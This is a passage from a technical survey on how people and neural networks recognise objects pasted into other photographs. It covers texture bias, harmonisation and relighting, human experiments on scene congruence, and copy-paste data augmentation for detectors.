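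In a follow-up, the team filled the silhouettes with small crosses. People still named the cat or the butterfly, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" or "nematode". All four are ImageNet labels, so a classifier trained on ImageNet can label the pattern as well as the cat. Jain and colleagues also got "crossword puzzle" when they blacked out squares of ordinary photographs. Models trained on both pictures and text resembled people more closely overall, but not when the overall shape was distorted or was the only cue.

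These findings are compatible with those of Burgert and colleagues, because a network can depend heavily on local parts, as they found, and still be poor at recognising an object from its outline alone. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests how well models use overall arrangement, without setting shape against texture. Its pairs of pictures show different objects built from the same patches, so a model can tell them apart only by how the patches are arranged.

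Vision-language models have a similar weakness. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), models had to find the same flat shape in another picture. When both its texture and its orientation changed, every model matched fewer than 80% of the shapes correctly, while people were right nearly every time.

### What the dispute implies for a pasted object

A pasted object keeps its texture. The elephant in the living room still has an elephant's skin as well as an elephant's outline, so a texture bias doesn't directly explain why a network would miss it. The bias could explain the influence of the room, though. Carpet, wood and upholstery cover most of the picture, and a classifier that adds up evidence from small areas might well find more evidence for "sofa" than for "elephant". Burgert and colleagues' objection about background textures describes the same imbalance,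 which is an effect of context and would occur even if the elephant's style matched the room.

If networks depend mainly on local shape, flaws that damage parts of an object, such as a mask that cuts off an ear, are the most harmful. Moderate differences in sharpness should matter less, since the networks in the table kept between 76% and 95% of their accuracy with much of the texture smoothed away. Colour should matter even less, since a network that keeps 92% of its accuracy without any colour can probably still recognise an elephant that is slightly too blue. Strong tints could be more harmful than removing colour, though, because training collections include black-and-white photographs but hardly any bright blue elephants.

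The weakness that He's team found matters most for drawings and cartoons. A cartoon dog has no fur, and its flat colours carry little information, so a network has to rely on the outline and a few simplified parts. It would be no surprise if the network failed to recognise the dog, and it would probably also fail if the cartoon were on its original page.

All of these experiments altered whole pictures or showed objects without a natural scene. They measure how networks respond to unfamiliar textures, shapes and colours, so they can't show whether a network has additional trouble when a sharp, grainless object is pasted into a soft, grainy photograph of a room.

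### How harmonisation works

The simplest kind of harmonisation matches two statistics, the mean and the spread (standard deviation) of the pixel values. The program calculates both for the object and for the scene, then changes each pixel of the object, usually one colour at a time:

new value = (old value − object mean) × (scene spread / object spread) + scene mean

Suppose the object's pixels have a mean value of 180 and a spread of 20, and the scene's pixels have a mean of 90 and a spread of 40. A pixel of 200 is 20 above the object's mean. The scene's spread is twice as large, so the difference doubles to 40, and the new value is 90 + 40 = 130. A pixel of 150 is 30 below the object's mean, so it becomes 90 − 60 = 30.

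Matching a pasted object's brightness and contrast statistics to those of the new scene is right if the object came from a hazy photograph and the new scene is dim with strong shadows, because the object then becomes darker and gains contrast. But the statistics also depend on what the pictures contain. A polar bear is bright because its fur is white, and a forest is dark partly because leaves are dark. Matching the bear to the forest darkens it even if the light in both photographs was identical.

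Matching can also alter features that a recogniser needs:

- The average step between the object and the scene falls from 90 to 0, so the outline may become fainter, as it can with Poisson blending.
- Differences inside the object double. Two neighbouring pixels of 180 and 184 become 90 and 98, which exaggerates the skin's texture and the camera's noise alike.
- Very dark pixels lose their detail. The formula turns 130 into −10 and 120 into −30, and the program has to set both to 0.

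So a composite that looks better to a person might be harder for a detector, particularly if the object's brightness had made it stand out.

According to *MV-CoLight*, researchers long treated harmonisation, relighting and shadow generation as separate tasks, and learned methods have largely replaced simple statistics. A network can learn from its training pairs that white fur should stay fairly white in a forest, which no formula based on two averages can do.

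### Relighting and redrawing

Suppose a white mug was photographed with a lamp on its left, giving it a pixel value of 200 on the left and 80 on the right. If the lamp in the new scene is on the right, the correct values are roughly 80 on the left and 200 on the right. Matching the mean and spread can't swap the values, because the formula always keeps the brighter of two pixels brighter.

Relighting does this by changing an object's shading while preserving its shape and material. One approach, inverse rendering, estimates the shape, the material and the light from the pictures, then renders the object under the new light. It needs good estimates of all three, but the pictures leave them ambiguous. A dark patch on a mug, for example, may be paint or shadow.

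*MV-CoLight* skips these estimates. Its first stage takes the composite, a picture of the empty scene and a depth map, and directly predicts the corrected picture, including the shadow. The researchers trained it on data from more than 480,000 rendered scenes, combining objects and backgrounds from different lighting conditions. The rendering software can also show the object under the scene's own light, which gives the network a correct answer to learn from.

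The scores measure how closely a result matches this correct answer. On the simpler rendered scenes, a network that only harmonises colour scored 22.6 decibels and MV-CoLight scored 29.7, which correspond to typical errors of about 19 and 8 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. The gap was smaller on an outside collection, Objects With Lighting, where the errors were about 14 and 9. MV-CoLight had an advantage on the rendered scenes, which resemble its training data.

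A lower pixel error doesn't necessarily mean better recognition. A slightly wrong shade across a large table can add as much to the error as a serious flaw in a small cup, yet the shade may have no effect on whether a detector finds the cup.

Another solution is to use diffusion models, which regenerate the object inside a marked area with suitable light and shadows. On the same rendered scenes, diffusion-based systems scored only 12 to 19 decibels. This may be partly because they produce a different but equally plausible appearance, which scores poorly against a single correct answer.

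Style-aware compositing uses the same kind of generator to change an object's style to match a scene, for instance to add a photographed car to a pencil sketch. Systems from 2025 and 2026 try to extract the object's identity from its own picture and the style from the scene, but these two sets of features are difficult to separate. If the object's features are too weak, the result is a different car. If the style features also describe the scene's contents, parts of the scene can appear where the car should be.

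Redrawing an object with an image generator is a poor test of why a recogniser failed. A generator trained on many pictures of elephants may draw a more typical elephant than the one in the photograph. A detector might then find the elephant because its ears are now clearly visible, even if neither the lighting nor the style had been a problem.

### Testing whether harmonisation restores recognition

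The experiments described so far don't settle this question. The closest evidence comes from Zlotnikov and colleagues, who partly matched the object's brightness to the scene in two versions of blending. Detectors still missed more objects on unsuitable backgrounds, so partly matching the brightness wasn't enough to prevent all of these misses, though it may have prevented some.

A direct test could use a rendered elephant in a rendered room, always with the same pose, position and exact mask. It needs at least three versions:

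1. The room's own lamp lights the elephant.
2. The elephant has the light of a midday savanna, and the experimenter pastes it in unchanged.
3. The experimenter harmonises the elephant from the second version to match the room.

Suppose a detector finds the elephant in 90% of the first pictures, 80% of the second and 86% of the third. The wrong light then lowers the detection rate by 10 percentage points, and harmonisation recovers 6 of them. Misses and wrong labels need to be counted separately, because a fainter outline should mostly cause misses.

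Even this result wouldn't prove that consistency helped, since the harmonised elephant might be easier to recognise in any scene, for example because its stronger contrast brings out the ears. To check, the experimenter can paste both elephants into a sunlit savanna, where the unchanged elephant is the consistent one. If the harmonised elephant does better there too, its new appearance explains at least part of the gain. If it does better in the room but worse on the savanna, agreement with the scene is the more likely reason.

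The experimenter can then correct the colour, the direction of the light and the shadow, one at a time and in that order. The shadow is the easiest to isolate, because the experimenter can render the correctly lit elephant with and without it while keeping every pixel of the animal the same. The rendered pairs behind *MV-CoLight* and *A Bridge from Paste to Place* already include objects under matching and mismatched light, so much of the work would be running recognisers on them.

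## How people do on the same pictures

Recognising a pasted object and noticing that someone pasted it in are separate abilities. Most people can name the elephant pasted into the living room immediately, but if it is neatly blended they may not suspect an edit. They may also spot a cut edge around a small grey shape without knowing what the shape is. Viewing time affects both abilities. In everyday life people can look at a picture for as long as they like, but psychologists often show it for a fifth of a second or less.

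### Naming pasted objects after one glance

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, pasted COCO objects into other COCO photographs and asked people to name them. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, tested several networks on the same pictures. The full set has 2,259 pictures in 55 categories.

In each trial, a cross appeared for half a second, then a box marked the object's location for one second. The picture then appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant typed one word for the object, with no list to choose from. An answer counted as correct if it matched any word that other people had used for the object when they viewed its original photograph with no time limit.

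Each object appeared in one of four conditions:

- **Normal:** the original photograph, unchanged.
- **Minimal:** only the rectangle that encloses the object.
- **Congruent:** the object pasted into a photograph from its own category, such as a computer mouse in another picture of a mouse.
- **Incongruent:** the object pasted into a photograph from a different category.

Each pasted object kept the position it had in its original photograph. The pictures were 1,280 by 1,024 pixels, and the objects came in four size ranges, from 16–32 pixels to 224–288 pixels. At a typical viewing distance, the smallest objects spanned up to one degree of the visual field, about half the width of a thumb at arm's length.

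Bomatter and colleagues designed a network for this task, CRTNet, which has two streams. One processes a crop of the object, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and the other processes the whole picture at that size. A transformer combines the object's features with those of 49 regions of the picture and gives each label a probability. CRTNet also computes probabilities from the object alone, and a confidence p in them between 0 and 1. The final probability of a label is a weighted average:

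P(final) = p × P(object alone) + (1 − p) × P(object with context)

A clearly visible object can override a misleading room. Suppose the object alone gives "elephant" a probability of 0.9, but the living room lowers it to 0.2. If p, the weight on the object-alone probability, is 0.8, the final probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the elephant is small and blurred and p is only 0.3, the final probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

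DenseNet, a standard convolutional network, received only the crop. Both networks learned the task from ordinary COCO photographs, not from composites. The table gives the percentage of objects named correctly, with standard errors of up to 3.6 points.

| Object size | Viewer | Normal | Congruent | Incongruent | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–32 pixels | People | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
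| | CRTNet | 50.2 | 43.9 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| | DenseNet | 13.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| 56–72 pixels | People | 66.8 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 38.9 |
| | CRTNet | 78.4 | 81.4 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| | DenseNet | 45.4 | 42.3 | 39.7 | 46.4 |
| 112–144 pixels | People | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| | CRTNet | 91.5 | 87.3 | 51.1 | 76.6 |
| | DenseNet | 67.1 | 62.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 |
| 224–288 pixels | People | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
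| | CRTNet | 92.9 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
| | DenseNet | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 74.9 |

Moving the largest objects to a congruent background lowered people's accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 88.7% to 70.7%, compared with 5 points for CRTNet and 8 for DenseNet. For the smallest objects, people's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 18.8%, while CRTNet's fell only from 50.2% to 43.9%. So people do not easily recognise pasted objects at a glance, even when the new background suits the object.

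Some networks were less robust than these two. Bomatter and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN, the type of detector that missed the pasted elephant, after giving it the correct box. At the two middle sizes, it lost 17 and 12 points on congruent backgrounds, almost as much as people did.

### Where people and CRTNet lose accuracy

As with ImageNet-9, the congruent background shows how much of the loss comes from pasting and how much from changing the background's category. All figures are in percentage points.

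| Object size | People: pasting | People: change of category | CRTNet: pasting | CRTNet: change of category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–32 pixels | 37.2 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 56–72 pixels | 18.2 | 26.3 | −3.0 | 40.2 |
| 112–144 pixels | 12.9 | 27.2 | 4.2 | 36.2 |
| 224–288 pixels | 18.0 | 11.7 | 5.2 | 21.3 |

For the largest objects, the total loss is similar, about 30 points for people and 27 for CRTNet. But people lose most of it when the object is pasted, while CRTNet loses most of it when the background's category changes. CRTNet's good results on congruent backgrounds are therefore partly due to the backgrounds. For example, it can guess "mouse" from a photograph of a desk even if the pasted mouse is hard to recognise.

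DenseNet can't use the desk in this way because it receives only the crop. Its 8-point drop on the largest objects must come from changes inside the crop, such as the cut edge and the bits of new background around the object.

Much of people's drop in accuracy on the smallest objects is probably due to losing helpful surroundings. They named only 10.1% of these objects from the rectangle alone but 56.0% in the original photograph, so most of their correct answers depended on context. An object pasted into a congruent photograph is in a suitable scene but may not be in a suitable spot. For example, a mouse that lay next to a keyboard may end up in front of a window.

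People named more of the largest objects, however, from the rectangle alone (77.4%) than on a congruent background (70.7%). This suggests that pasting itself made the objects somewhat harder to recognise, apart from removing useful context. The evidence is weak because the difference is only about twice its standard error, and in another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments people named only 67.0% of the largest objects from the rectangle.

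Zhang and colleagues suggest three reasons why congruent backgrounds helped people less than the original ones: wrong relative sizes, unnatural boundaries, and the loss of cues specific to the original picture. Their experiment can't separate these, but Bomatter and colleagues tested wrong sizes and positions without cutting and pasting. In rendered household scenes, they lifted an object 25 centimetres into the air, put it somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom, or enlarged it to two, three or four times its normal size.

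Each of these changes lowered people's accuracy, even enlarging objects, which normally makes them easier to name. People were much less accurate on small objects that were both floating and in an unlikely place than on the same objects against plain backgrounds. None of the rendered objects had a cut edge, so wrong sizes and positions can harm human recognition without one. The 18-point loss on the largest pasted objects therefore does not measure how much cut edges or mismatched lighting affect people.

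### Limits of the comparison

People could type any word, but the networks chose from 55 labels, so random guessing would give a network about 2% accuracy. The drops within each row of the first table are more informative than comparisons between people's scores and a network's. Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that a completely fair comparison is close to impossible, partly because people have decades of visual experience.

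Marking the object's location also removes one of the main ways to fail, which is not finding the object. A detector has to find the elephant before labelling it, and in the elephant study it sometimes produced no box at all. Zhang and colleagues' participants knew where to look, so their results show how well people name a pasted object, but not how often they overlook one.

The enlarged crop gives the networks another advantage. It makes an object 24 pixels wide more than nine times as wide, which lets the network apply its filters at many more positions on the object, although it adds no detail. People saw the same object at its original size for a fifth of a second, on their own screens at home.

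The experiment is evidence that pasting an object into a photograph can reduce people's accuracy more than that of a network trained only on photographs, when people see the composite for 200 milliseconds with the object marked. It doesn't show that the network would do better than people if the object were unmarked or if people had time to look.

### Objects in the wrong scene

Psychologists studied how scenes affect object recognition long before they compared people with deep networks. According to *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes*, Biederman and colleagues found in the 1970s that people identify objects better in coherent scenes than in scrambled ones. In 1982, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz found that people were worse at detecting objects in line drawings when the objects violated the normal relations with their scene, for example by floating in the air.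 However, *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) reports that later researchers criticised the method of early line-drawing experiments and had trouble replicating the effect.

Davenport and Potter (2004) used photographs with objects pasted into them, such as a priest in a church or on a football field. Participants saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes, and then typed the object's name. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, repeated the experiment in Italian with the original 28 pictures and 12 new participants. They followed each picture with a jumble of scene fragments, which interrupts the brain's processing of the picture. The participants correctly named 77.4% of the objects in suitable scenes and 56.0% in unsuitable ones.

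All of these pictures were composites, so pasting alone can't explain the 21-point difference. But colour might have contributed, because some objects matched their suitable scenes, as the priest's robes matched the church wall. Munneke and colleagues therefore made new greyscale composites and paired objects of similar shape, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp. Each lamp appeared once in a street and once in a living room. Accuracy was 63.0% in suitable scenes and 49.7% in unsuitable ones, so colour can't be the whole explanation.

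Guessing could still account for part of the effect. Raters accepted "priest" but not "person", so a participant who saw only a robed figure could get the answer right by guessing from the church. The experiments show that the scene affects the name people give, but they don't show whether it makes the object look clearer.

The background still influenced people when they knew where the object was. In two further experiments, Munneke and colleagues marked the location in some trials, either with a small cross beforehand or with a red rectangle around the object. Across both experiments, accuracy was 54.3% in suitable scenes and 47.6% in unsuitable ones, and the marks did not significantly change the gap. The box in Zhang and colleagues' experiment therefore probably didn't stop the background from affecting people's answers.

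The background seems to have this effect only if it shows a recognisable scene. In *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition*, people named objects better on suitable scenes than on unsuitable ones, but the researchers found no significant difference when they replaced the scenes with textures that kept only summary statistics, or with controls for colour. When Zhang and colleagues placed objects on synthetic textures, people did slightly worse than with the rectangle alone. But people still benefited as much from the surroundings even when Zhang and colleagues blurred them moderately, with a standard deviation of up to 8 pixels.

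### Earlier comparisons with networks

Researchers had compared people and networks on objects with random natural backgrounds before Zhang and colleagues did. In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2015) rendered 3D models of airplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships and pasted the images into photographs from the web. People saw each composite for 25 milliseconds, followed shortly by a burst of visual noise, and pressed one of five keys.

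People's accuracy was 10% lower with photographs as backgrounds than with plain grey ones when the objects varied least in size, position and angle, and 25% lower when they varied most. On the hardest composites, two of the eight deep networks did about as well as people, and the deepest network did better. In *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) then tested 89 people and two networks on four categories. Both networks were more accurate than people, but the same kinds of variation were hard for people and networks.

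We can learn little from these results about networks trained only on photographs. In both studies, the researchers used ImageNet networks to extract features but trained the final classifier on more than a thousand composites of the same kind as the test pictures. The human participants had only a few practice trials. Training on random backgrounds also removes the benefit of relying on them, as it did with ImageNet-9.

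In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) separated objects from backgrounds instead of recombining them. They trained one version of AlexNet, an early deep network, on photographs cropped to a rectangle around the object, and another on photographs with that rectangle blacked out. They tested both versions and a group of volunteers on 127 broad categories. The volunteers took about two minutes per picture.

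| Picture shows | People | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 81.25% | 75.32% |
| Background only | 18.36% | 41.65% |

People were better with the object and much worse with the background, even though they had plenty of time. They did rely heavily on context in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the original surroundings raised their accuracy on tiny objects from 10.1% to 56.0%, but those participants could still see a small shape. A desk can help someone decide that a small grey blob is a mouse, even though the desk alone may not be enough to suggest one.

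Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, pasted photographed objects onto plain white, congruent and incongruent backgrounds. They showed each picture to 40 people for 32 milliseconds, again followed by an interrupting pattern, and asked them to choose the object's name from a list of 27. People did best on white backgrounds, then on congruent ones, and worst on incongruent ones. The networks did at least as well on congruent backgrounds as on white.

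The networks in that study were versions of ResNet with 6 to 152 layers, and the deeper ones lost less accuracy on incongruent backgrounds. Adding noise to the object alone hurt performance modestly on congruent backgrounds but severely on incongruent ones, which confirms that the networks were also using the scene. The comparison with people is rough because the networks received larger, centred objects, while people saw smaller ones in any of nine positions.

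The scene still affects more recent designs. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, compared 14 networks trained on ImageNet, both convolutional networks and transformers. All 14 classified objects more accurately in congruent scenes than in incongruent ones, as people do.

### What more time does

Seijdel and colleagues mention that the background affects how well people recognise objects less when no interrupting pattern follows these pictures. Its effect therefore depends partly on how much processing the brain can complete, even when the picture disappears quickly.

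Zhang and colleagues found that showing pictures for 50, 100 or 200 milliseconds made little difference to people's accuracy. But all three durations are short, and the brain can keep processing a picture after it has gone unless another pattern interrupts it. When the researchers showed an interrupting pattern after 50 or 100 milliseconds, people benefited less from the original surroundings. Showing it after 200 milliseconds didn't have this effect. They gave people unlimited time only with the original photographs, so we can't tell from their results how far accuracy on composites would recover with more time.

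Rotated objects are an analogous case. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 kinds of object without backgrounds, upright and in unusual poses. Participants chose between two names, so guessing would give 50% correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
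|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

People were about as accurate as the classifiers on unusual poses when they saw each picture for 40 milliseconds. With unlimited time, they made almost no errors and took only two seconds on average.

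The classifiers' score depends partly on how Ollikka and colleagues chose the poses. Nearly half were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified. On the poses EfficientNet got right, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, still far below people with unlimited time. The result for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, shows that a large gap isn't inevitable, although Ollikka and colleagues note that its training data may have included the objects, which were available online.

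The classifiers were about as accurate as people who had 40 milliseconds, but they tended to fail on the same pictures as one another and not on the ones those people got wrong. The classifiers labelled a stretcher "matchstick", probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. This fits with the much larger shape study by He's team, in which no network matched the human pattern of results.

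The parts of a large pasted object are still visible, as they are in a rotated one, so people would probably recover much of their accuracy if they could keep looking. This would explain why the elephant in the living room seems so easy on a printed page. But an object 20 pixels wide contains little detail, however long people look. They could use the extra time to study the surroundings, but an incongruent background might mislead them further.

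### Noticing that an object was pasted

None of these naming experiments measured whether people noticed the editing. Someone could type "elephant" without seeing the outline around it, or see the outline and still type the wrong word. To measure this, researchers would need to ask a separate question, such as whether anything in the picture was pasted. They would also need to include unedited photographs, because otherwise a participant who always answered "yes" would get a perfect score.

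People can notice some signs that an object was pasted in without recognising the object. They have to recognise a zebra to find it odd in a living room, but they can notice a jagged outline or a fringe of the original background around an unfamiliar object. They should also be able to notice wrong lighting on an unfamiliar object, since people can often tell roughly where the light in a scene comes from.

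People are surprisingly poor at noticing inconsistent lighting. In *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes*, an MIT memo that became a journal article in 2005, Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2001) tested whether people notice when the lighting differs from one part of a scene to another. Participants struggled to quickly detect even large, deliberate inconsistencies in complex arrangements of objects. People also often overlook incorrect cast shadows in pictures of natural scenes.

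One likely reason people miss inconsistent shadows is that vision has to separate an object's colour from the light that falls on it. A white mug still looks white when a shadow crosses it, although the camera records much darker pixels. A visual system that discounts shadows in this way may keep little information about whether they all point in the same direction. This insensitivity applies to quick judgements in complex scenes, and a person who has time to compare two shadows may well find the error.

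People can therefore name a pasted object correctly and still miss a serious lighting mismatch. If an experimenter checks the harmonisation of test composites only by eye, a large error in the direction of the light can remain, and its effect on the recogniser may have little to do with how visible it is to people.

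## Training on pasted objects

Pasting an object into a new scene makes it harder for people and networks to recognise. Researchers still add composites to training data because detectors trained on them often do better on ordinary photographs. Each composite must show the object with a correct label and must not lead the detector to rely on cues that real photographs lack, but it doesn't have to look convincing.

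Researchers train on pasted objects mainly because it reduces the work of labelling. *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues, 2020) puts the time needed to outline COCO's objects by hand at 22 hours of work per 1,000 objects. Once an object has an outline, a program can paste it into thousands of other photographs and compute its mask and box in each one.

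Pasting also separates an object from its scene. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026), which trains networks to describe individual objects, explains that cropping and recolouring can't do this because every version of an elephant photograph they produce shows the same savanna. If the elephant is pasted into a street, the two images have only the elephant in common, so training a network to describe the elephant the same way in both discourages it from including the savanna in its description.

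### How copy-paste augmentation works

Data augmentation means training on altered versions of the training images, such as flipped or cropped copies. Copy-paste augmentation adds images made by pasting labelled objects into other images. In Ghiasi and colleagues' version, a program does the following:

1. It picks two training images at random.
2. It resizes each by a random factor between 0.1 and 2, then crops the image or fills the empty area with grey. It also flips some images left to right.
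3. It picks a random subset of the objects in one image.
4. It pastes them into the other image, using their masks and the compositing equation.
5. It corrects the labels of the objects that were already there.

Suppose a dog's box runs from pixel 200 to pixel 300, and a pasted chair hides the part of the dog to the right of pixel 260. The program removes the hidden pixels from the dog's mask and ends the box at 260. If the chair hides the whole dog, the program deletes the dog's label, because training would otherwise penalise the detector for missing a hidden dog.

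The program pastes objects without regard to the scene, so a giraffe can end up next to a footballer at a very different scale. Ghiasi and colleagues estimate that 46.8% of their composites move objects from an indoor photograph to an outdoor one or the reverse.

### Choosing a suitable place

In *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018) pasted objects at random places in photographs from Pascal VOC, a collection with 20 categories. They tried several kinds of blending, no blending, and distractors, which are pasted objects from other categories that the detector should ignore. No combination improved on ordinary training.

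They therefore trained a second network, the context model, to choose places for the objects. It receives part of a photograph with one box blacked out and learns to predict whether the box held an object, and of which category, or only background. To augment a photograph, the program draws 200 random boxes and runs the context model on each. If the model gives a category a high score, the program looks for an object of that category that fits the box and pastes it there. It pastes at most two objects per picture and picks the blending method at random, with no blending as one of the options.

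*On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), a longer paper by the same three researchers, reports results for detectors trained on one category at a time, with 1,464 training photographs in total. Average precision, at an overlap threshold of 0.5, was 58.0 with ordinary training, 56.9 with random pasting and 64.0 with the context model. The effect of random pasting varied widely between categories. It raised the score for birds from 48.8 to 55.1, perhaps because birds appear in many kinds of scene, but lowered the score for tables from 61.0 to 45.3.

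The advantage of the context model shrinks as training data grows. The gain was about 2 points when one detector learned all 20 categories together, which gave it about 20 times as many labelled objects. On COCO, which has 118,000 training photographs, Dvornik and colleagues used Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. It scored 38.6 with ordinary training, 36.9 with random pasting and 39.1 with the context model.

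### Is it the scene or the paste?

Random pasting could hurt detection because the scene is wrong, or because the object has a cut edge and the wrong light. Dvornik and colleagues tried to separate these causes with two further experiments on five Pascal VOC categories. In one, they pasted every training example of the category into a random scene, so the detector was trained only on pasted examples of it. In the other, they enlarged every object by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 and pasted it back over the original, which kept the scene but added an artificial edge.

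| Training images | Aeroplane | Bike | Bird | Boat | Bottle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 58.8 | 64.3 | 48.8 | 47.8 | 33.9 | 50.7 |
| Photographs plus random pastes | 60.2 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 50.7 |
| Every object pasted into a random scene | 44.0 | 46.8 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 15.5 | 33.8 |
| Every object enlarged in place | 60.1 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 48.0 | 34.8 | 51.6 |

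(The averages here come from the five scores. Both papers print 48.7 for the first row, which makes the gain from enlarging look like 2.9 points instead of 0.9.)

Pasting every object into a random scene lowered detection scores by 17 points, but pasting every object back into its own scene did not lower them. Dvornik and colleagues conclude that blending artefacts and lighting differences are not critical for detection, and that the missing context probably lowered the scores.

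The experiment is weaker evidence about edges and lighting than this conclusion suggests. As in Li's compositing check, both sides of the join come from the same photograph, so the step at the edge is small. The variety in size may also have helped the detector enough to hide a small drop in accuracy. On lighting, the longer paper describes a slight colour change to the pasted objects, but the shorter paper reports the same five scores without mentioning one.

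Dvornik and colleagues' own work on COCO also suggests that artefacts matter somewhat. To limit the harm from artefacts, they lowered the probability of pasting from 0.5 at the start of training to 0 at the end. When the probability stayed constant, even the context model did no better than ordinary training.

Dvornik and colleagues tested all of these detectors on ordinary photographs, so the scores don't show how detectors cope with composites.

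### Random pasting on COCO

Ghiasi and colleagues found that pasting objects at random was enough to improve detection. They trained seven versions of Mask R-CNN on COCO with and without pasting, and all seven did better with it, by an average of 1.3 points for boxes and 0.8 for masks. When they used a tenth of the COCO photographs, the gain for boxes was 4.8 points, or 6.9 when they resized images over a narrower range. A detector trained on three quarters of COCO with pasting did about as well as one trained on all of COCO without it.

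Pasting helped rare categories the most. LVIS is a collection with about 1,200 categories, many of which have only a few labelled examples. Pasting raised the strongest detector's mask score from 26.0 to 32.1 on rare categories and from 39.8 to 41.9 on frequent ones. Showing the photographs with rare objects more often during training also helped. In a simpler training scheme, this raised a detector's score on rare categories from 9.7 to 15.4, while pasting raised it to 12.8. Doing both raised it to 18.4.

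These results conflict with those of Dvornik and colleagues, who found that random pasting lowered Mask R-CNN's score on the same collection by 1.7 points. Ghiasi and colleagues trained for much longer and resized images over a much wider range, but they also saw gains with short training and with ordinary resizing, so neither difference alone explains the conflict. A difference in label correction might. Dvornik and colleagues describe deleting the box of an object that a paste almost completely covers, but they don't mention shrinking the boxes of partly covered objects. If those boxes stayed too large, random pasting would have added wrong labels, though neither team tested this.

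Ghiasi and colleagues also compared pasting with and without blending. Compared with ordinary training, copy-paste raised one detector's score from 48.5 to 50.0 for boxes and from 42.7 to 43.7 for masks. The scores were the same whether or not the program softened the pasted objects' masks with a Gaussian blur.

### Why blending mattered in the kitchen

Blending made no difference on COCO, but it helped in the kitchen experiments by Dwibedi and colleagues. Different blending methods explain part of this disagreement. Ghiasi and colleagues tested only Gaussian blending on COCO, and that method brought just a small and uneven gain in the kitchen experiments. The larger gain there came from combining several kinds of blending.

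The most plausible explanation for the rest is that COCO composites also contain unpasted objects. Every product in the kitchen training images had a cut edge, so a detector could find all of them by their edges. In a COCO composite with, say, seven original objects and three pasted ones, a detector that relies only on cut edges misses seven of the ten, and training penalises each miss. The detector may still learn that a cut edge means an object, because every cut edge in the composites belongs to one. But this does little harm on ordinary photographs if the detector has also learned to find objects without cut edges.

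The two tasks differ in other ways that could matter. A kitchen detector has to find one brand of granola bar, while a COCO detector has to recognise dogs of every breed. Dvornik and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why random placement works for particular products but not for categories, since a product's exact look matters more than its surroundings. COCO also has far more varied examples than the kitchen collection, and a network with less to learn from may depend more on a simple cue such as an edge.

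These explanations are untested. A direct test would be to train detectors on the same objects, vary the share that are unpasted, and measure how much blending helps at each share. If unpasted objects are the reason, the benefit of blending should shrink as their share rises.

*Bg-Mix* (Srivastava, Grah and colleagues, 2026), a recent study of virus detection, fits this explanation. It pasted viruses from one electron microscope image onto a background from another, altering about half of the training images. Averaged over 18 combinations of other settings, hard edges raised the score by 1.1 points and blurred edges by 0.8. Blurring the edges brought no benefit here either, although the study compared edges on only one collection and with one detector.

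The same experiments also compared backgrounds. Each image in the collection shows only one kind of virus, so the background could help predict the label. When the viruses kept their original positions, backgrounds from any class raised the score by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for backgrounds from the same class. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the context model. Backgrounds from any class may have helped more because they broke the link between background and label, as random backgrounds did in ImageNet-9.

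Srivastava and colleagues also tried ordinary copy-paste with two detectors on two image collections. It raised one detector's scores by 2.2 and 2.6 points and lowered the other's by 0.2 and 1.8, so not every detector gets the benefit that Ghiasi and colleagues found on COCO.

### Generated objects and backgrounds

Image generators can now supply the objects, the backgrounds or both. *X-Paste*, an early example, generates objects with Stable Diffusion and cuts them out with a segmentation network. Generated objects bring new kinds of label error. *Gen-n-Val* (2025) reports that some earlier systems generated more than one object in pictures meant to contain one, or drew poor masks.

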